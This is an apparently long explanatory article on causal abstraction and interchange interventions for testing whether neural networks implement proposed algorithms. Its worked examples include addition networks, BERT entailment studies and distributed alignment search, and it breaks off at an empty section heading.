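# Explaining neural network decisions with causal abstraction: methods and case studies

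## What it means for an algorithm to explain a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple description of a complicated system gets the system's causes and effects right. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI systems, use it to test claims of the form "this neural network solves the task by running that algorithm". Supporting such a claim takes more than showing that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. The researcher also changes something inside the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether their outputs still match.

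Anyone who has a neural network's file can inspect every number in it and repeat every operation, so the low-level causal facts are already known, as *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out. But people can't tell from a few billion multiplications whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy, to take two examples from a Stanford AI Lab blog post. An algorithm with three or four named variables could help with questions like these, provided that it describes the network accurately and isn't merely plausible.

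### Inside a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are called activations, and each list is an activation vector. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer does its computation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

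Most of the networks in this line of research are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. At every position the model holds one vector, the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token and its position. The components in each layer take their input from this vector and add their results back to it, so *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a "shared communication channel".

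Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention moves information between positions by computing how relevant each position is to the current one and adding a weighted mixture of what they hold. In models that write text from left to right, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, while in BERT, an older model for analysing whole sentences, it uses positions on both sides. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within a single position and computes something new from what the stream already contains there. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for possible next tokens or for a set of labels.

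A "place" in a transformer is therefore often a pair of coordinates, such as the residual stream after layer 4 at the seventh token.

### The addition network

Comparing a network with an algorithm requires describing both in the same terms, as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the others. Both a short program and a network fit this definition, with the network's activations as its variables. An intervention overrides one variable's rule and fixes the variable at a chosen value, and the variables downstream are then computed by their usual rules.

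*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that takes three digits x, y and z and outputs their sum. Suppose the network never makes a mistake. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two digits and then the third, as a person might. As a causal model, that algorithm has an intermediate variable S₁ = x + y, a second variable w that copies z, and an output S₁ + w. But a network could equally well add y and z first, or all three at once. All these algorithms give the same output for every input, so testing the network's outputs cannot show which one it uses.

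The hypothesis becomes testable once it includes an alignment, a proposed pairing of the algorithm's variables with places in the network. Suppose S₁ is paired with a place L₁ and w with a place L₂. Formally, an alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and a leftover group that matches nothing in the algorithm. For each variable of the algorithm, it also gives a map from the activations in that variable's group to the value they represent.

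Suppose the base input, the one to process, is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the algorithm computes S₁ = 3 and outputs 6. If S₁ instead takes its value from the source, which is 9, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, the researcher runs it on the source and records the activations at L₁, then runs it on the base, replaces the activations at L₁ with the recorded ones, and lets the remaining steps proceed. This is an interchange intervention. Many papers call it activation patching, though some also use that name for cruder edits such as setting activations to zero. If L₁ plays the same role as S₁, the network will output 12, even though the correct sums for the base and source are 6 and 15.

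Suppose the network outputs something else. If the answer stays at 6, whatever L₁ holds made no difference on this pair. If it changes to 15, the sum of the source, L₁ carried all three numbers, including z. An answer of 9 would be consistent with L₁ carrying only one of the three. Any of these results refutes the claim that L₁ plays exactly the role of S₁. They don't refute the algorithm, because the partial sum might be stored elsewhere in the network, so the next step is to test another location.

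A success also has to be interpreted carefully. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three larger than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would be 12 whether the place carried x and y (4 + 5 + 3), y and z (1 + 5 + 6), or x and z (4 + 2 + 6). The Stanford AI Lab's version of the example happens to avoid this ambiguity. Its base is (1, 3, 5), its source is also (4, 5, 6), and the predicted output is 14. If the rest of the network simply adds what it receives, only a place that carries the first two numbers and not the third gives 14.

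### From an exact match to a score

The full claim covers every pair of inputs. Write C for the algorithm and N for the network, with a for the base and a′ for the source. The condition for S₁ is

$$C^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

where the superscript means that the variable, or the place, takes the value it has on a′. There are 1,000 possible triples of digits, hence a million ordered pairs to check, and w needs its own million. If every equation holds, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under this alignment.

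Testing an algorithm with several intermediate variables can also require swapping them together, each using a different source input. Geiger and colleagues use a task whose input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes and the last two shapes both form matching pairs, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm has one variable for each pair, recording whether it matches. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable alone, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for both together. The network they built by hand for this task passes every one of these tests.

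Even an exact match supports only a fairly modest claim about roles. A place that kept x and y side by side, without ever adding them, would pass all the tests for S₁, because the alignment may map many different activation states to one value. Later proofs showed that the match can become uninformative if the maps may be arbitrarily complicated. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, to be complemented by other theory.

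Trained networks rarely come near the exact condition on real tasks anyway. Training is approximate, and a network that gets some answers wrong can't match an algorithm that gets them all right. A strict yes-or-no verdict would throw out an explanation that works 98% of the time along with one that never works. The usual remedy is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a variable V paired with a place L, and a set P of test pairs with base b and source s,

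$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = C^{V \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy, with the algorithm's output as the correct answer. Using different inputs makes the test harder, and a network with perfect task accuracy can still score well below 1.

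What counts as a good IIA depends on the task. If L₁ in the addition network did nothing, it would still pass whenever the base and source had the same partial sum, as 6.7% of pairs do. In the shapes task, a useless place would pass 56% of the single swaps, because there are only two possible answers. An IIA of 0.6 would therefore be decent evidence in the addition task but almost none in the shapes task.

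An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, proposed an earlier graded notion that uses the largest discrepancy over all interventions, so one bad failure is enough to produce a poor score. IIA tolerates occasional failures, which makes it practical for messy networks but less reassuring where a rare failure would be serious.

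### Where the theory came from

None of this began with neural networks. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, wanted to know when two causal models of different detail can both be right about the same system, as when physicists describe a gas by its temperature instead of by its molecules. Their example of how this goes wrong is cholesterol. Trials of diets that raised total cholesterol disagreed about whether it was good or bad for the heart. Total cholesterol lumps together LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so the effect of raising the total depends on which one goes up. No consistent causal model can have the total as its variable. Their condition for a legitimate change of level, which they call an exact transformation, is in its simplest form

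$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here L is the detailed model, H is the simple one, and i is an intervention on L. The map ω translates i into an intervention on H, and τ translates the resulting state of L into a state of H. Intervening on L and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to H.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found this definition too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω could hide real differences between two models. They tightened it in stages until they reached constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level ones and the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. In one of their examples, 99 voters in three groups of 33 vote in an election, and two advertisements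 may or may not run. A model that keeps only the three group totals and the winner correctly predicts the effects of the advertisements. Like any abstraction, though, it covers only some interventions. It can't predict what happens if voter 3 changes sides, because no intervention on a group total corresponds to that change.

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied constructive abstraction to trained networks, with swaps as the interventions. The definition suited this use because it allows a single variable to correspond to a whole vector of activations, and allows the algorithm to be much sparser than the network, in which nearly everything connects to everything else. Networks are also unusually good subjects for causal experiments because a researcher can measure and set any activation exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

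Constructive abstraction still assumes that each variable has its own neurons, whereas real networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. The 2025 statement of the theory by Geiger and colleagues removes this assumption by allowing a researcher to re-express the activations in new coordinates before matching them to variables, which makes it possible to swap a learned subspace of a vector. The same paper describes many other interpretability techniques as special cases of causal abstraction.

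### Why not simply read the activations?

An older and less demanding approach is to train a probe, a small model that reads some piece of information from a network's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that work with probes between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but they caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence.

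Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that adds three digits to show that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. The network has three internal units. The first computes x + y, the second computes x + y + z, and the third keeps z, but the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first unit will recover x + y perfectly, and a researcher who stopped there might report that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. But replacing the first unit's value on (1, 2, 3), which is 3, with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, leaves the output at 6, which shows that this explanation is wrong. Probes are still useful for deciding which places to test first.

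Attribution methods measure causal effects by scoring how much each part of a network contributed to an output. One popular method, integrated gradients, moves the activations gradually from a baseline (often zero) to their actual values and adds up the effect on the output along the way. But a single score for each part doesn't show what that part computes. Suppose a network adds four digits using one unit to sum the first pair and another to sum the second. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each unit holds 7, the output is 14, and integrated gradients correctly assigns 7 to both units, even though they sum different digits. Replacing one unit's value with the value it has on another input distinguishes the units. With values from (1, 1, 8, 8), replacing the first unit's value gives 2 + 7 = 9, and replacing the second's gives 7 + 16 = 23.

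LIME, another widely used method, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Because it uses only outputs, two networks that behave identically get the same explanation even if they work quite differently inside. Its proponents consider this an advantage, and for some purposes it is, but not for finding out how the network arrived at its answer.

### What this offers for a single decision

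*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) follows a tradition in philosophy on which explaining an outcome means finding what made the difference to it and being able to say what would have happened had things been different. A successful abstraction explains individual outputs in this way. The addition network answered 6 to (1, 2, 3) because the partial sum was 3 and the stored third number was 3. If the partial sum had been 9, the answer would have been 12. If the first two digits had been swapped, the partial sum and the answer would have stayed the same. When a network decides on a loan or a diagnosis, the values of the intermediate variables are roughly what a person affected by the decision would ask for.

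An algorithm explains a particular decision only as well as it matches the network on that input. We can't tell from an IIA of 0.9 whether the decision at hand is one the hypothesis gets wrong. When Geiger and colleagues had only partial success with a real network, they limited their conclusions to a subset of inputs within which every swap came out as predicted. A more direct way to check a single decision is to run a batch of swaps with that input as the base and count how many the algorithm predicts correctly.

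## Stating a hypothesis and testing it: how BERT judges entailment

Unlike the addition network, trained networks make mistakes, so a swap can fail either because the proposed algorithm is wrong or because the network is bad at the task on those inputs. Studies therefore usually start with a behaviour that the network performs reliably. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and discards every input that the network gets wrong before running any swaps. In its simplest experiment, this removes only about 0.3% of the inputs, because the network, a small GPT-2 language model trained on a logic puzzle, is right 99.7% of the time. If a network were right 70% of the time, the same filter would remove 30% of the data, and the explanation would cover only the inputs that the network gets right.

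The inputs also have to allow controlled changes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studies how models keep track of what characters in a story believe. Most existing tests of this ability were too hard for the models. One dataset, BigToM, was easy enough, but changing a single element made some of its stories incoherent. In one story, opening a gate releases floodwater, and if the gate stays closed, the rest of the story doesn't make sense. The researchers therefore wrote simpler stories of their own.

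The next step is to state an algorithm that the network might follow, along with rivals that would give the same answers. In the logic puzzle used by Li and colleagues, the answer is "true" if statements A and B both hold, or if C holds. One way to solve it is to work out "A and B", then check C. A logically equivalent way is to work out "A or C" and "B or C", then check that both are true.

Swaps can distinguish between rival hypotheses only if the researcher picks the right pairs of inputs. Suppose one hypothesis is that a certain place in the network holds the value of "A and B", and the rival is that it holds "A or C". Take a source input where A and B are true and C is false, which makes both true. If only B is true in the base input, both hypotheses predict that the swap will change the answer from false to true, so a success supports them equally. If only A is true in the base input,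 their predictions differ. The first hypothesis still predicts "true", but the rival predicts "false", because "A or C" was already true and the answer also requires "B or C", which is still false.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The researchers start with a set of candidate models that all fit the observed data. They run an intervention on which at least two candidates disagree, eliminate those that the result contradicts, and repeat until no allowed intervention can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every allowed intervention, including those that nobody ran.

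They tried this on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes 26% of the time, as often as labels based on colour did. It took an average of 13.6 interventions per image to work out what a network was responding to. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is correct. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, some guarantees were void without any outward sign, although twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of them.

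### Swaps that should change nothing

For many pairs, the algorithm predicts that the swap won't change the answer. Passing such a test is weak evidence because, as in the addition and shapes tasks, a place in the network that has no effect on the answer also passes whenever the network gets the base input right.

These pairs are still worth including because they help detect places that hold more information than the hypothesis says. If a place holds the source's final answer instead of one value used to compute it, a swap that should leave the output unchanged will sometimes change it. But most of the support for a hypothesis has to come from pairs where the algorithm predicts a particular change and the network's output changes in that way.

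### One variable: nouns and "not"

An early version of the method appears in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which studies natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the first makes the second true. If it does, the label is "entailment". In the paper's dataset, MoNLI, the two sentences differ by one noun. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". The reverse order is labeled "neutral", because children who aren't holding flowers might be holding other plants. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the labels. Of the 2,678 examples, 1,202 contain "not".

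A BERT model trained on SNLI, a standard collection of inference examples, got 94.4% of the MoNLI examples without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would have given 50%, so BERT behaved almost exactly like a rival algorithm that compares the nouns and ignores "not". This failure was not apparent from its 90.8% score on SNLI's own test. SNLI's training data has only 38 examples with negation in both sentences. After further training on negated examples, BERT got 90% right on negated sentences about nouns it had never seen negated in training.

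The correct algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the premise's noun is more specific or more general than the hypothesis's noun. If the sentences contain "not", the algorithm reverses this relation; otherwise it returns it unchanged. If BERT now followed this algorithm, a swap should leave the answer the same when the base and source have the same noun relation, and flip it when they have opposite relations. Whether the source contains "not" should make no difference.

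Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might store the noun relation: the vectors at each of 12 layers for the two nouns and for a marker token at the start of the input. Testing every ordered pair of examples takes about 7 million swaps per place, too many to run at all 36. They ran a random sample of swaps at each place, then ran all 7 million at the one that looked most promising, the hypothesis's noun at layer 3.

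The algorithm didn't fit every pair, so they looked for groups of inputs within which it fit perfectly. They treated each example as a point in a graph and joined two points when the swaps between them came out as predicted in both directions. A clique, meaning a set of points that are all joined to one another, is then a set of inputs on which the algorithm passes every test. Finding the largest clique isn't feasible in a graph this size, so they used a greedy search that keeps deleting poorly connected examples until only a clique remains.

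Even if the chosen place had no effect on BERT's answers, every pair of examples with the same noun relation would pass as long as BERT answered both correctly. Each relation accounts for half of MoNLI's examples, so a useless place could produce a clique of over a thousand examples. The researchers therefore accepted only cliques that contained both noun relations. Their search first removed the examples with the fewest successful swaps that changed the answer.

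Geiger and colleagues found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had produced random answers, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the four cliques cover only 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset, and the largest involves 13 of the 69 specific nouns in MoNLI. The result supports a claim about how BERT handles some families of nouns, but it is much weaker evidence about how BERT handles negation in general. They point out that larger cliques may exist, because BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, or in only part of a vector.

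Later papers studied the same phenomenon. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applied distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a vector to swap, to a BERT model trained on MoNLI. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) measured how two features of the input, word relations and the surrounding context, affect the answers of several models. It found that some high-scoring models had weaknesses and that some lower-scoring models had advantages.

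### A whole tree: sentences with two quantifiers

The 2021 study *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the source of the addition example, also examines a much more complicated algorithm. It uses MQNLI (multiply quantified natural language inference), a dataset from *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019). Each sentence follows a template, as in "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". The subject and object each have a quantifier ("every", "some", "no" or "not every") and an optional adjective, and the verb can have an adverb, a negation or both. Each pair of sentences is labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The template allows more than 10²⁶ different examples.

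The vocabulary is deliberately simple. Two nouns or verbs in matching positions are either the same word or unrelated, so the hard part is working out how the quantifiers, negations and modifiers combine. The algorithm that does this comes from natural logic, a way of reasoning directly with phrases instead of translating them into formulas. It uses seven relations between two expressions.

| Relation | Example | What it means |
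|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | The two cover exactly the same things |
| Entailment | crow, bird | The first falls entirely within the second |
| Reverse entailment | bird, crow | The second falls entirely within the first |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | Everything is one or the other, and nothing is both |
| Alternation | cat, dog | Nothing is both, but some things are neither |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | Everything is at least one, and some things are both |
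| Independence | hungry, hippo | None of the above |

The algorithm lines up the two sentences and works up a tree, combining the relations between matching words into relations between noun phrases, then verb phrases, then negated verb phrases, and finally whole sentences. At each step, a fixed rule gives the relation between the larger phrases. For example, "animal" and "dog" stand in reverse entailment, but "every animal" and "some dog" stand in entailment, because if every animal sleeps, some dog sleeps. (The dataset assumes that there are dogs.) The relation at the top of the tree determines the label.

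Geiger and colleagues also used this tree to choose the training data. They wanted a test that was hard but fair, so the training examples show every rule in the tree applied to every possible input. A simple learner that knows the tree's shape can then solve the whole task by memorising the result of each step, but memorising complete sentences is of little use. The networks of 2019 did badly on the test, even though they also received the correct relation for each pair of smaller phrases during training. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time, reached 98.4% on the training data but only 52.5% on the test. The best network reached 90.3%, but the researchers had built the tree into its architecture. They thought the standard networks failed mostly because they compressed each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two.

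In the 2021 study, BERT, which can compare words across the two sentences at every layer, scored 88.5% on the test. A BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, scored 46.3%, and guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. Nobody had built the tree into BERT, so the question was whether it had learned something like the tree or had found another way to get the answers.

### One swap, then a million

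One variable represents the relation between the two object noun phrases. In an example base input, the premise is "some kid kicks some large rock" and the hypothesis is "some kid kicks some rock". The variable's value is entailment because "large rock" entails "rock". "Some" preserves that relation at each step up the tree, so the label is "entailment".

Suppose the source has the premise "every kid kicks every rock" and the hypothesis "every kid kicks every large rock". Its object phrases, "rock" and "large rock", are in the opposite order, so their relation is reverse entailment. But the "every" before them reverses this relation. Kicking every rock entails kicking every large rock, so the label is again "entailment".

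If we replace the base's object relation with the source's, it becomes reverse entailment. The two uses of "some" preserve that relation, so the algorithm's output changes to "neutral", as if the base example were about whether kicking some rock entails kicking some large rock.

This is a good test because the obvious alternative hypotheses all predict "entailment" instead of "neutral". If BERT doesn't use the chosen place, the answer stays "entailment". The result is also "entailment" if the place holds the source's final answer, or if it holds the relation between the verb phrases one step further up, since "kicks every rock" entails "kicks every large rock". A result of "neutral" therefore favours the object relation over all three alternatives. It isn't conclusive, because a swap that merely scrambled BERT's computation might also produce "neutral". This is one reason to include swaps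 that should produce the other labels. For instance, if the base were "some kid kicks some rock" followed by "some kid kicks some large rock", swapping in the relation between "large rock" and "rock" should change "neutral" to "entailment".

Many other pairs would not have tested the hypothesis. For example, if the two sentences of the base have unrelated verbs, such as "kicks" and "paints", the label is "neutral" whatever the relation between the objects, so swapping that relation should not change the label.

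The researchers tested the tree one variable at a time, searching layers and token positions for the place that best matched each variable. Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible alignments "astronomically large" when alignments can include parts of vectors and groups of vectors, so any such search covers only a fraction of them. To keep the number of swaps manageable, they used 1,000 examples, which give one million ordered pairs of base and source.

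They then used the same graph method as in 2020. They joined the two examples about kicking rocks if the swap gave "neutral" in both directions. With the roles reversed, the algorithm also predicts "neutral", because kicking every large rock doesn't entail kicking every rock. The largest clique for a place is the largest group of inputs within which that place behaves exactly like the variable. This is a much stricter standard than a high average, since a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same clique. Li and colleagues later relaxed this standard in a method for finding where an explanation fails.

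### What the swaps found in BERT

The researchers found locations in BERT that played the same role as some of the tree's variables across sizeable groups of inputs. The relation between the object noun phrases had its best match at layer 4. They found far less of the tree in the BiLSTM.

The BERT result is more impressive than the one from 2020 because the algorithm is much more specific. With seven relations and several levels of phrases, a swap can go wrong in many more ways than with a single two-valued variable. But the researchers tested the variables separately, and each clique covers only some of the inputs, so the result doesn't establish that BERT runs the whole tree from bottom to top on any given sentence. BERT might compute some phrase relations as the algorithm does but combine them differently. Researchers who need a network that follows the entire tree can train one to do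 so.

The BiLSTM got more than half of the answers wrong, so there was little reason to expect it to contain the tree. Comparing it with BERT suggests that the method doesn't find large cliques in every network, but a BiLSTM that performed the task well would have been a better test of whether BERT's success is related to its internal structure.

### Probes found the information almost everywhere

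The 2021 study also trained probes on the same networks, and these could recover the tree's relations from almost any location in BERT. The probes alone would have given little reason to single out layer 4 for the object relation.

In 2020, probes had likewise recovered the noun relation at 34 of the 36 places, missing only the marker token at the first two layers. A powerful probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network, so the researchers used small probes and checked that these did poorly when the labels were random. The information was therefore available at those 34 places, whether or not BERT used it.

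The probe results suggested a different location from the one the researchers chose. At layers 3 and 4, the marker token carried the noun relation clearly but the final answer only weakly, as one would expect of a location that stores an intermediate result before BERT uses it. The sampled swaps instead favoured the hypothesis's noun at layer 3. Since the researchers ran the full set of swaps only there, the marker token may also play a part.

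## Finding where a network stores a variable

Locating a variable in a network means identifying a layer, a token position, and the part of the activation vector there that carries the variable. The early entailment studies swapped whole vectors, so they identified only the layer and position. Most later methods look for the relevant part of the vector, and they differ mainly in how much they learn from data. More flexible methods tend to score better, but they carry a greater risk that a success comes from the method's own training rather than from the network.

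### Whole vectors, neurons and features

Swapping whole vectors requires no training, so a success cannot be an artifact of training. Swapping the whole vector is enough when it holds little besides the variable. But a residual stream vector usually holds many things at once. If it holds both a city's country and its language, swapping it changes both.

The obvious refinement is to swap only some of the numbers in the vector, which researchers in this area call neurons. Nobody can try every subset of 4,096 neurons, so the usual approach is to learn a mask. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, give each neuron i an adjustable number mᵢ and set the neuron to

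$$h_i = \big(1 - \sigma(m_i/T)\big)\, h_{\text{base},i} + \sigma(m_i/T)\, h_{\text{source},i}$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so each neuron starts out as a blend of its values on the two inputs. Training adjusts the mᵢ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions, and a penalty discourages large masks. The temperature T falls during training, which pushes each blend towards one input or the other and produces a list of neurons to swap.

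A mask can also select from other units, such as principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. (They are the singular vectors of the activation data after subtracting the mean.) But activations can vary a lot along a direction that has little to do with the variable.

Another choice is the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Huang and colleagues used 16,384 features for vectors of 4,096 numbers. These features are attractive for exploring a network because they exist before anyone states a hypothesis. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, so passing a vector through the autoencoder changes it a little even without a swap. The larger this error, the less the result reflects the original network.

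### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its directions from the swaps themselves. The researcher picks a place in the network, where the vector has d numbers, and a size k for the subspace. The method then looks for a matrix R with d rows and k columns, where the columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Multiplying a vector h by Rᵀ gives its k coordinates in the subspace. The swap is

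$$h = h_{\text{base}} + R\,(R^\top h_{\text{source}} - R^\top h_{\text{base}})$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the source's coordinates and the base's. R turns this difference back into a vector of d numbers, which the researcher adds to the base's vector. The resulting vector has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and matches the base in every direction perpendicular to the subspace.

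To find R, the researcher first prepares pairs of inputs and runs the algorithm on each pair, with the variable V swapped, to get the predicted answer. R starts out random. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the network's output after each swap and the algorithm's answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(C^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here p_R is the probability that the network assigns to an answer after the swap. The loss is small when the network assigns high probability to the algorithm's answers. Gradient descent then changes R slightly to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen, so only R changes.

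If an algorithm has two variables, each gets its own columns of one larger matrix, so their subspaces can't overlap. Extending the matrix to all d directions gives a rotation of the whole vector, and this rotation is the alignment map in DAS.

### A rotation in two dimensions

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced DAS, illustrates it with a network so small that we can check every swap by hand. The inputs p and q are each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the network should output "true" only if both are true. It has two neurons, whose weights rotate the input by 20 degrees:

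$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

To find where the network stores p, we use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping p in the algorithm makes both inputs true, so the answer should become "true". If we swap only the first neuron, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer stays "false". If we swap only the second, the sum is −0.34 + 1.28 − 1.8 = −0.86, and the answer is again "false", so neither neuron stores p by itself.

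Let R be the single column (0.94, 0.34). The base's coordinate along this direction is 0.94 × (−0.34) + 0.34 × 0.94 = 0, and the source's is 0.94 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 1.28 = 1, which are the values of p. The swap adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base's vector, which gives (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true".

In this case the swap reproduces the source's whole vector, because the two inputs differ only in p. With (0, 0) as the base, the algorithm predicts "false", since q is still false. Swapping the whole vector incorrectly gives "true", while swapping only along R gives (0.94, 0.34), a sum of −0.52, and the correct output, "false".

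The rotated direction passes the test on all 16 ordered pairs. The first neuron passes 15, the second passes 11, and the whole vector passes 12, the same number that a location with no effect on the answer would pass. Someone who saw only the first neuron's IIA of 0.94 might well stop searching. In a real network, a variable may be spread over hundreds of neurons, and there may be no single neuron that comes close to passing every test.

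### Hierarchical equality

The paper's first test on a trained network, rather than one built by hand, used a task called hierarchical equality. The rule is the same as in the shapes task ("true" if both pairs match or neither does), but the four objects, w, x, y and z, are random vectors. The network made no errors on vectors it had not seen in training, where memorising objects would not have helped.

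The proposed algorithm is also the same, with one variable for each pair. With 16 neurons per layer and the largest subspaces tested, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm at the first layer, where guessing would give about 0.50. A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 0.60. The researchers also replaced the learned rotation with the closest alignment to individual neurons, which scored 0.73. Anyone who searched only over neurons would therefore have rejected a correct hypothesis.

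At the second layer, the best score for this network fell to 0.57, and at the third it was 0.50. By then the network has presumably combined the two relations into its answer, so they can no longer be swapped separately. The scores are the best of three runs and come from the same pairs that trained the rotation, so they show that a suitable subspace exists for those pairs but not how well it would work on new ones.

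As with the partial sum in the addition network, a place that only stored w and x could also pass these tests. To check, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair and looked for a part that carried the identity of w. The IIA was about 0.51, no better than chance, so the network seems to store the relation between w and x without keeping the objects themselves.

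BERT gave the opposite result on the entailment examples with "not". At layer 9 of the marker token, DAS found subspaces that matched both the noun relation and the presence of negation, with an IIA of 1.00. But the subspace for the relation split almost perfectly into one part for each noun, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so it stored the two nouns rather than the relation between them. This doesn't refute the algorithm, but it means BERT works out the relation later than the first result suggests.

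DAS was also tested on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. It couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the input, because some of the many random directions happen to produce the desired outputs. A high IIA from a very large search space therefore needs more checking. Later work on misleading subspaces found problems in trained language models too.

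### Learning the size of the subspace

With DAS, the researcher must still choose k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. A subspace that is too small misses part of the variable, and one that is too large can pick up other information. For a vector of 1,024 numbers, trying every k would mean training 1,024 times for each variable at each place in the network, so in practice people try a few sizes.

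Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size something that training can adjust, in a method they call Boundless DAS. It learns a full rotation, numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d, and gives each variable the coordinates between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Gradient descent can't move a boundary in whole steps, so the boundaries start out blurred. Coordinate i takes a share Mᵢ of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where

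$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

The temperature β controls how sharp the boundaries are. Suppose b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 100. With β = 10, coordinate 90 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 110 takes 27%, so moving b₂ slightly changes the output slightly, which gives training a gradient for adjusting b₂. With β = 1, the same shares are over 99.99% and under 0.01%. Training lowers β gradually, and in the final test every share is exactly 0 or 1.

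One training run thus replaces the search over subspace sizes. This made it practical to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, where the rotation alone has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Wu and colleagues found two true-or-false variables that Alpaca uses to judge whether a price falls within a given range. They still had to repeat the search at each layer and token position. The loss they give also has no term that favours a small subspace, so training finds a size that fits well but may not be the smallest that would work.

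### Changing one attribute without the others

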